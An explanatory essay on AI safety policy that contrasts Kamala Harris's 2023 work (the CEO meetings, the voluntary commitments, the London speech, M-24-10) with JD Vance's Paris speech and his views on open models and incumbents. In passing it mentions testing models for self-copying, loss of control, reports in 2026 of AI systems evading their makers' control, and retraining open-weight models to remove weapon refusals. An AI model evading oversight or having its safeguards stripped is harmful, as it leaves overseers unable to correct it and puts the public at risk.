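# Kamala Harris and JD Vance on AI safety

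## Harris and the AI companies in 2023: the May meeting and the July commitments

JD Vance succeeded Kamala Harris as vice president of the United States, and each became a public voice of their administration on artificial intelligence. Harris, a Democrat and former attorney general of California and senator for the state, served under Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025. Vance, a Republican who worked in venture capital before Ohio elected him to the Senate, has served under Donald Trump since then. They have taken nearly opposite positions on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and on how far government should push the companies that build them.

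A vice president has little formal power over AI. Under the Constitution, the vice president presides over the Senate, breaks its ties and is next in line to the presidency. The president issues executive orders, and the departments that write rules on AI answer to the president. But a vice president speaks for the administration, so companies and foreign governments treat a prepared speech as a statement of its policy. A vice president can also convene meetings. During the 2024 campaign, Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued in Digital Planet's *If Kamala Harris Was the Czar of Anything, It Would Be AI* that Harris had been Biden's AI "czar" in all but title. By this Chakravorti meant someone who brings agencies and outside parties together without executive powers of their own. Chakravorti wanted the Harris campaign to advertise this record, so the account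 is sympathetic, but most of what Harris did on AI in 2023 can fairly be described as convening.

By the spring of 2023 Washington had two sets of worries about AI. The first came from the technology's sudden progress. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and prominent researchers signed it. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announced he had left Google and warned of the technology's dangers. The second set of worries concerned uses of software that broke existing law, such as biased hiring tools. In late April the Justice Department's civil rights division and three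 other federal agencies had jointly promised to use their existing powers against such harms.

### The meeting of May 4

On May 4, 2023, Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Sundar Pichai of Google and Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Nine senior officials also attended, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. The meeting was closed, so most of what is publicly known about it comes from the participants. According to the White House (2023) readout, they discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to verify that the systems are safe and work as intended, and how to protect them from attackers. Biden "dropped by" to tell the executives that they must make sure their products are safe before releasing them.

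Harris published a separate account the same day, *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023). She told the executives that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal ..." for the safety and security of its products. The legal responsibility was the most concrete, since she added that every company must comply with existing law. On new law, she said only that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations" and supporting legislation. She presented AI as a continuation of her earlier work. As attorney general she had set up a privacy enforcement unit and acted against online scams and harassment, and as a senator she had taken part in the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The dangers she listed followed from that record and included threats to safety and security, civil rights, privacy, and public faith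 in democracy, but not human extinction.

The executives gave little away. They agreed that more safeguards were necessary and promised to keep talking. The administration had its own measures ready that morning, and it set them out in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023):

- The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, for a total of 25.
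- Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would open their models to a public test at DEF CON 31, that summer's edition of a large hacker convention. Thousands of participants would probe the models on a platform built by the company Scale AI, and the developers could then fix what the testers found.
- The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, would publish draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI that summer. The draft came out in November, with Harris's London speech.

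None of the three required anything of a private company. The hacker test came closest, because it opened commercial models to people who worked for neither the government nor the developers, but the companies had volunteered for it.

### Labor and civil rights leaders, July 12

Harris held her second meeting on July 12 in her ceremonial office, with ten leaders of advocacy organizations and no AI companies on the guest list. The guests included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI; and the heads of groups for older people, Latinos, disabled people and fair housing.

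Harris spoke to the press for eight minutes and said that she planned to listen more than talk (Gaynor (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*). She rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting people, a phrase she would use repeatedly. CyberScoop reported that she also said "we should not dampen or in any way slow down innovation" that improves people's lives, a position her critics on the right tend to overlook.

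The guests raised harms that had already happened or that their members feared would happen soon. In interviews for theGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Wiley cited an Amazon hiring algorithm that had learned from white men's résumés and marked women down, and a medical algorithm that treated Black and white patients differently. Shuler worried about jobs. She argued that public employment has been a route into the middle class for many Black workers, and that officials were now talking about using AI to make government more efficient. Wiley wanted rules to prevent discrimination, while Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, stressed that much of it was already illegal.

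The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) credits the guests with three examples: older people targeted by scammers using AI, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers pushed by automated trackers to skip breaks. An official had given reporters the same three, almost word for word, before the discussion began. So these harms were already on the administration's agenda, and Harris had invited people who could speak about them with authority. She was using her office to present consumers, workers and minorities, alongside the laboratories, as groups with a stake in AI policy.

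### The eight commitments

Nine days later, on July 21, seven companies made a set of public promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The promises added no new legal penalty for a company that broke them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has the full text, in which the companies undertake to:

1. Test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with both their own staff and outside experts. The tests should look at help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, at hacking, at control of physical equipment, at a model's ability to copy itself, and at bias.
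2. Work toward sharing information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a common forum.
3. Guard the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Only staff who need access should have it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
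5. Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images, along with tools for checking whether a company's own system made a given item. Text is left out.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support training for students and workers.

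The commitments include some of what the July 12 guests had asked for. Bias appears in three of the eight items, and the watermarks address part of the worry about scams. For workers, the text offers only training, with nothing on warehouse surveillance or layoffs. The item on self-copying relates to the other set of worries, about loss of control, where AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

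On September 12 eight more companies signed up: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. That made 15.

### Harris's part in them

It is unclear how much of this was Harris's doing. Biden announced the July commitments himself and told the companies that they had a "fundamental obligation" to make safe products, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). An Associated Press article in Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023), credited the White House as a whole. Raimondo and Zients, not Harris, hosted the companies that signed in September.

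The administration's own accounts of Harris's role varied with the occasion. For the September event, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that "the President and Vice President" convened the four chief executives in May. For Harris's trip to London, it named only Harris as convening them in *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), "resulting in" the commitments from all 15 companies. Chakravorti went further and wrote that Harris had obtained the commitments.

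Some evidence connects Harris's May meeting to the July commitments. The meeting covered openness, evaluation and security, and the July text has an item on each. Harris had also ended her May statement by saying that she expected follow-through within weeks. But nine other officials attended the meeting and the president joined it, so it is weak evidence that she alone produced an agreement eleven weeks later, and the White House did not name the people who negotiated the wording. It is safer to say that Harris led the first high-level meeting in a process that the White House staff and the Commerce Department continued and Biden concluded.

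### What the promises were worth

The obvious objection to the commitments is that nothing happens to a company that breaks them. The text provides for no auditor, deadlines or penalties. Several of the verbs are also vague. Companies "work toward" sharing information and "prioritize" research, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to prioritize something. The White House told the public in September that companies would test their systems before release, but the numbered item on testing doesn't say that the tests must happen before release.

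A less visible weakness is the commitments' narrow scope. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the examples for July 2023 included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Five of the eight items have this limit, so those items didn't cover any product the companies were already selling, and a company that never released anything stronger than GPT-4 would have no obligations under them.

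Some of the promises also covered things the companies already had reason to do. The text describes unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", which a business would protect without a White House request. A company could meet the fourth item by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty program. The eighth is close to a product plan. I would not say this of the whole list, though, because publishing the results of adversarial tests, including unflattering ones, puts a company at a real disadvantage to its competitors.

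These features also make compliance hard to score. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a report on a new model, but they can't see who has access to the model's weights. If the company described its defenses in detail, the weights would be easier to steal.

Defenders reply that the commitments were only ever meant as a start, and the record supports them on the intention. In the July text, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and called for new laws, oversight and enforcement. Harris called them "an initial step" in London that November. Within days of the July announcement, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described them as a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial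 Intelligence Companies* (2023)). Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding rules to take time and thought the commitments might serve as a framework for them (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023)).

Congress did not follow up on this first step, and a year later Chakravorti wrote that it had done "precious little". The Biden administration had called the voluntary promises temporary, but in September 2026 Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a new set, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported.

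### From the commitments to state law

Binding rules came from the states instead. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, effective in 2027, according to a Fox News opinion piece. Illinois had enacted its own law by October 2026. If these laws grew out of the 2023 commitments, the "first step" defense looks much stronger.

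The state AI measures resemble the 2023 commitments. SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, according to Center Forward (2026). This is roughly the sixth commitment made legally binding. Fortune (2026) reported that the Illinois bill borrowed from the California and New York laws, which require developers of large models to have protocols against catastrophes such as biological weapons. Those dangers came first on the 2023 list for red-teaming. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. The 2023 signatories had already promised to disclose their safety procedures.

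Other parts of the laws have no source in the 2023 commitments. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires companies to report incidents, and the commitments include neither. The commitments also cover watermarks, research on bias and help with climate change, which are outside the core of the three laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes that core as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

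The laws' drafting history also suggests that the White House was not their source. State legislators sponsored them: Scott Wiener in California, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores in New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen in Illinois. These five signed the joint statement in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). Wiener's law grew out of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised outside testing in the 2023 commitments, but they lobbied against SB 1047, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* recounts, and Newsom vetoed it.

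"Basis" is therefore too strong a word for what the commitments gave the states. They put on record that leading companies had agreed several practices were reasonable, which probably made it harder to call those practices unworkable later. The state legislatures added legal force and the duties that go beyond the commitments.

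## Harris's London speech of November 2023 and the measures tied to it

Harris gave her fullest statement on AI safety in a sixteen-minute speech to about 250 guests at the US Embassy in London on November 1, 2023. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was holding the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Harris joined it the next day. Two days before the speech, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which gave AI tasks to agencies across the government and required developers of the most powerful models to hand over their safety-test results. White House officials told Politico that Harris had been pressing colleagues for a timeline since June because she wanted a finished order to take with her.

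### The argument of the speech

According to the White House transcript, Harris began with the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley: AI-enabled cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger millions of people. Harris said that people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity, and that they "demand global action".

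She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples: an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (fabricated images that look real), a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and people around the world who can't tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made disinformation. Harris asked whether these were "not existential" for the man, the woman, the father's family and democracy.

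Harris used these examples to define AI safety, which she said must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

Harris used "existential" in two senses. An existential risk is normally a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but in her examples the word means something closer to "ruinous for the person affected". Her argument doesn't really need this second sense, because a wrongful imprisonment deserves a remedy whatever anyone calls it. She had to show that such harms belong under AI safety as well as under civil rights or consumer law, and she relied on the force of her examples to do so.

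A White House official said in a background note that many people in the debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, while Harris wanted governments to deal with both kinds of threat (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The official added that she often asked "existential to whom?"

Harris didn't mention loss of control among the extreme dangers of AI, though the summit's British hosts had put it on the agenda alongside misuse.

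Harris devoted the rest of the speech to remedies. She again rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She described the companies' voluntary commitments of that summer as a minimum and argued that promises would not be enough because, without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over their customers, public safety and democracy. She asked for legislation that would strengthen safety "without stifling innovation" but endorsed no particular bill.

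### What she announced

The White House fact sheet for the trip has four main measures:

- **The US AI Safety Institute.** The Commerce Department would set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It would write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and carry out its own evaluations, including red-teaming. It would also advise regulators on watermarks, discrimination and privacy.
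- **Draft rules for federal agencies' own use of AI**, which the White House budget office opened to public comment that day.
- **Thirty countries' support for a US declaration on military AI.** The declaration calls for legal review, rigorous testing, trained personnel and compliance with the laws of war. Twenty-four of the 30 countries were European. China, Russia, India and Israel were not on the list.
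- **More than $200 million from ten foundations**, among them Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, for work on subjects such as democracy, workers and international rules.

The measures depended on Biden's order to different degrees, which mattered when Trump later revoked it. The draft rules carried out an instruction in the order, but they also rested on a 2020 statute, the AI in Government Act. The order told NIST to write testing guidelines but didn't mention an institute, although Harris spoke of the institute as part of the order. The institute could therefore outlive the order, but it had no statute behind it either. The foundations' money was private, so it didn't depend on the order. The military declaration dated from February 2023, eight months before the order, and a later framework, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, required American military uses of AI to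 follow the declaration.

### At Bletchley Park

Harris represented the United States at the summit in Biden's place, as The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures* reported. Sunak had his main success on the opening day, when the United States, the European Union and China signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The second day was for a smaller group of like-minded countries, with national security as a main subject.

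Harris told reporters afterwards that the American role had been "to require that there be some understanding and appreciation" of the full spectrum of risks (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*). In her London speech she had said that present harms feel existential. She now went further and suggested that the definition of an existential threat may depend on whom it harms.

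A reporter asked whether the other leaders were starting to share her view. Harris answered that the American voice had been significant and that civil society groups had gained a place in the discussions, but she named no government that had changed its position. The Bletchley Declaration mentions bias and privacy, but its signatories had agreed on the text before Harris arrived, so it isn't evidence that she persuaded anyone there.

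The summit led to practical cooperation. Britain was founding an AI safety institute, and Harris and Sunak discussed how it would work with its American counterpart. On April 1, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed an agreement to develop common tests, run at least one joint exercise and explore staff exchanges. That autumn the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results.

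### Objections to the speech and to the definition

Some of the first complaints were about timing. Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023) reported that British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington of trying to overshadow Sunak. Harris had also invited research groups to a closed event at the embassy on the summit's first day, so some guests might leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's core focus. A source in the British technology department was calmer but admitted "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

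Sunak told Harris that the speech was "incredibly significant". He was her host and would probably have praised it anyway, but it does seem to have done little damage to his summit. China signed the declaration, and South Korea and France agreed to hold the next two summits.

Politico's Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt called the speech a "gentle rebuke" to a summit with a "laser focus" on existential risks that had not yet materialized. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, later reprinted their article as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak’s AI summit kicks off* (2024). Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, thought the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than the current ones.

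Harris and Clifford both denied that governments had to choose between present and future dangers, but for opposite reasons. Harris thought the present harms were serious enough to consider alongside the extreme ones, and Clifford thought the extreme ones were already close. Later events have favored Clifford's view. By September 2026 there were alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, a danger Harris had left out.

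Harris's supporters liked that she had tied safety to ordinary life. Toccara Baker, an American marketing executive living in Britain, said after the speech that Harris had "brought it down to a level" where people could think about their own day-to-day lives. In July 2024, as Harris was gathering support for her presidential run, Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, praised her in writing for protecting Americans from "real-world harms that are happening right now". The group had already organized a letter of thanks the year before. Another argument on this side is practical. Harms that have already happened leave victims and records, so officials can measure them and find out whether a remedy works, which they can't do with a catastrophe that hasn't occurred.

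Harris's definition, however, leaves almost nothing out, so it doesn't help officials in a small office decide what to do first. The risks it covers also require different expertise. Someone who can judge whether a model would help a person make a pathogen is probably not the right person to audit a benefits algorithm. A politician who regards anti-bias rules as censorship may also come to distrust biosecurity testing because it carries the same label. Vance rejected the safety framing as a whole in Paris in 2025, although it is hard to know how much Harris's definition contributed to that.

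In practice, the Biden administration had the institute concentrate on the most capable models, while the budget office's rules covered many of the present harms that the federal government itself might cause.

### M-24-10

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) received 208 written comments on the draft rules, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB Director Shalanda Young issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, and Harris presented it to reporters.

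Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and most had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI systems. The strictest rules applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that affects people's safety or rights. As set out by Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an agency had to do the following before it used such a system:

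1. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit, the people it could harm and the quality of its data.
2. Test the system in conditions as close as possible to those of real use.
3. Have someone who had not helped develop the system review the results.

The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators and review it at least once a year.

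An agency had further duties when a system affected people's rights. It had to check whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, and consult the communities affected. It had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. Where practicable, it also had to offer them a human review and a way to opt out.

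Harris explained the rules with an example (O'Brien, 2024, *U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren’t harming people*). If the Veterans Administration wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients in its hospitals, it "would first have to demonstrate that AI does not produce racially biased diagnoses." Under the memo, the hospital system would compare the tool's accuracy for patients of different races, using realistic cases. If the tool missed more disease in Black patients, the agency would have to fix it, and if it could not prevent unlawful discrimination, it would have to stop using the tool for its decisions. Harris's wording was somewhat stronger than the memo, which required agencies to look for significant disparities and reduce the harmful ones, not to prove that a system had no bias.

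Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or switch the systems off. There were several ways around this:

- The risk practices did not apply to the intelligence agencies, and nothing in the memo applied to AI inside national security systems.
- A chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.
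- An agency could ask for one extension of up to a year.

The waiver was the provision most open to abuse, because the officer who granted it worked for the agency that wanted the system. The publication rule was the main check on such abuse.

The memo protected few of the people Harris described in her London speech because it bound only federal agencies. It did not apply to a private insurer's algorithm or an abusive partner's use of deepfake software. It covered face recognition at airport checkpoints but not a city police department's use of it to search for a suspect, and agencies did not have to make the memo's practices a condition of federal grants. Addressing those cases required the legislation Harris had asked for.

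### What Trump's administration kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the order's requirement that developers share their safety-test results. M-24-10 lasted until April 3, when the new budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it with M-25-21. The AI in Government Act requires the budget office to issue guidance of this kind, so the administration could not rescind the memo without replacing it. By the time Vought replaced it, agencies had worked under the full rules for four months.

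Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. The rules in the appendix are closer to the old ones than that language suggests. Agencies still have chief AI officers, public inventories and published waivers, and they must still stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices. The main differences are these:

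| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under the strictest rules | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI, with a similar test |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Checks before use | Impact assessment, realistic testing, independent review | The same three |
| Bias | Compare results across demographic groups and correct harmful disparities | Assess effects on civil rights and plan against unlawful discrimination |
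| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
| Outside views | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and time and certified by the chief AI officer |

Under the memo, the agency that runs the veterans' hospital must still test a diagnostic tool and get an independent review of it. The memo no longer specifically requires the agency to compare the tool's accuracy for Black and white patients, the one thing Harris had promised in her example. Anti-discrimination law still applies to the hospital, but a violation would be harder to notice without that comparison.

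### The institute under two new names

The institute also survived, with a narrower job. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center was to work with companies on voluntary tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Britain had made a similar change that February, renaming its own body the AI Security Institute and announcing that it would not focus on bias. Both governments thus kept working on the security risks that Harris had thought were getting too much of the attention.

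Testing expanded in May 2026, when the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and some of the work takes place in classified settings (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). Through these agreements, the government regained some of the insight into unreleased models that Biden's order had required companies to provide.

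The center has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The center then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

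ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, described a center with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

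Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge of such work. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the center prominence and perhaps money. Outsiders can't check either view while the center's reports stay private. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it had not released that either by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

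The center still makes some of its work public. On November 24 it asked for public comment on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Evaluators use such measurements to judge, for example, how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon.

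## Vance's Paris speech of February 2025 and the views behind it

As a senator in 2024, Vance had two main complaints about AI. He thought a few companies were building left-wing bias into their models, and he suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out competitors. He repeated both complaints in his Paris speech in February 2025, three weeks after becoming vice president.

### Vance on AI in the Senate

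The complaint about bias began with Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024 its image generator produced pictures of racially diverse people even in historical scenes where that made no sense, and Google blamed the way it had tuned the system. Vance and two other Republican senators, Cynthia Lummis and Mike Lee, wrote to the company to demand an explanation. *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI*, published by Lummis's office, lists other offending answers, including one in which Gemini gave no verdict on whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society.

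In a post on X that March, Vance acknowledged that AI carried risks and said one of the biggest was that a partisan group would use it to spread left-wing bias. "The solution is open source," he wrote. Politicians usually use the term to mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run or modify them.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers decides how the model is trained and what standing instructions it gets, and users can change neither. A user who dislikes an open-weight model's slant can remove the instructions, retrain the model on other examples or switch to someone else's modified version. Open weights are a reasonable answer to bias, because no official has to decide what counts as neutral, but they work badly for most other dangers. The same retraining can remove a model's refusal to help build a weapon, and a developer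 can't recall the weights after publishing them.

Vance explained his suspicion of large companies at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on July 11, 2024. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he began by admitting that he had safety worries of his own, such as believable chatbots that would help predators reach children. But he feared that this "legitimate concern" would justify rules that "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He had noticed that the chief executives who spoke of "terrible safety dangers" and wanted Congress to act quickly often ran companies with a head start in AI. Economists call the problem he described regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep out smaller rivals.

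Vance put the point to Morgan Reed, who represented a trade association of small app developers. Reed agreed. He had told another senator that large companies can hire teams of lawyers to comply with complicated rules, while in a small business the "chief dishwasher is also the chief compliance officer". Reed's written testimony also opposed licenses for the large models on which other companies build their products. But he disagreed with Vance about the market. Reed denied that a handful of companies dominated AI, and he criticized the Federal Trade Commission's plans for reviewing mergers. Roll Call's *Once a tech investor, Vance is now Big Tech critic* (2024) reports that Vance had called for the breakup of Google and supported the commission's chair, Lina Khan, so he did not oppose all government action against technology companies.

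Four days after the hearing, Trump chose Vance as his running mate, and advocates of open models celebrated. Some attributed the line about open source to the hearing, but it came from the March post. VentureBeat's *Trump V.P. pick J.D. Vance praised for comments* (2024) could not find it in the hearing transcript.

### The speech of February 11

The AI Action Summit in Paris was the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, almost exactly as long as Harris had in London. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said at the start that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". He then set out four aims:

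1. **American AI as the "gold standard" worldwide.** The most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American-designed and American-made chips, and other countries would be welcome as partners and customers.
2. **No excessive regulation**, which he said could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. **No ideological bias.** He recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He also promised that American AI would not become a tool of "authoritarian censorship".
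4. **A "pro-worker growth path".** AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". Workers would have a seat at the table in major policy decisions.

In the speech's best-known line, Vance said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. The line came in a passage about electricity, in which he complained that some allies were driving reliable power off their grids just when AI companies needed it.

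His specific complaints about Europe concerned two older laws. He objected to the Digital Services Act because it made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He argued that protecting a child from a predator is different from keeping an adult from reading an opinion. He blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for compliance costs so high that some small firms blocked European users. He never named the EU's AI Act, although its first prohibitions had taken effect nine days earlier. His examples are therefore little evidence of how an AI safety law would work.

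Vance also warned governments against technology deals with authoritarian states. He named no country, but his examples, subsidized surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, pointed to China. He said such a deal meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" and repeated the old Silicon Valley warning that people who don't pay for a product are the product. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, free and with open weights. The release fitted both the danger he described and the remedy he had recommended in 2024, open models, which he did not mention in Paris. His warning applies better to DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, than to its weights, which anyone can run on their own machines.

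Vance repeated his Senate argument about incumbents almost unchanged. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent.

Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window, but focus matters". Many summaries leave out this last remark. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a supportive opinion piece, quotes it. But in PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, the commentator Christopher Hale remembered the speech simply as a call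 for less talk of guardrails and more of innovation.

Vance didn't say which safety concerns he would keep, but the rest of the speech gives some idea. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. This is safety work described as security, and the administration took the same approach when it renamed the AI Safety Institute that June.

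### How strong the argument is

Vance's argument about incumbents rests on fixed costs. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01% of that revenue on compliance, while a startup that has raised $10 million would spend half its money in the first year. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite the paperwork.

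Evidence for this comes from the GDPR, the privacy law Vance criticized. The economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated in 2022 that the law had driven out about a third of the available apps and halved the entry of new ones. Some of those apps may have been no loss, but people never got to try the ones that nobody built. Early rules in general have this problem. Victims of a harmful product can complain, but a patient who would have benefited from a diagnostic tool doesn't know that a rule prevented it. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which a developer must show that a product is safe before selling it, in favor of "permissionless innovation".

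The remaining argument for Vance's position is that if the United States slows its companies down and China does not, the restraint may only change which country leads. The world would then get the same technology from a government Vance trusts less.

Legislators can address much of the concern about fixed costs by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such an exemption doesn't address concerns about products that large companies decide not to release, or about the race against China.

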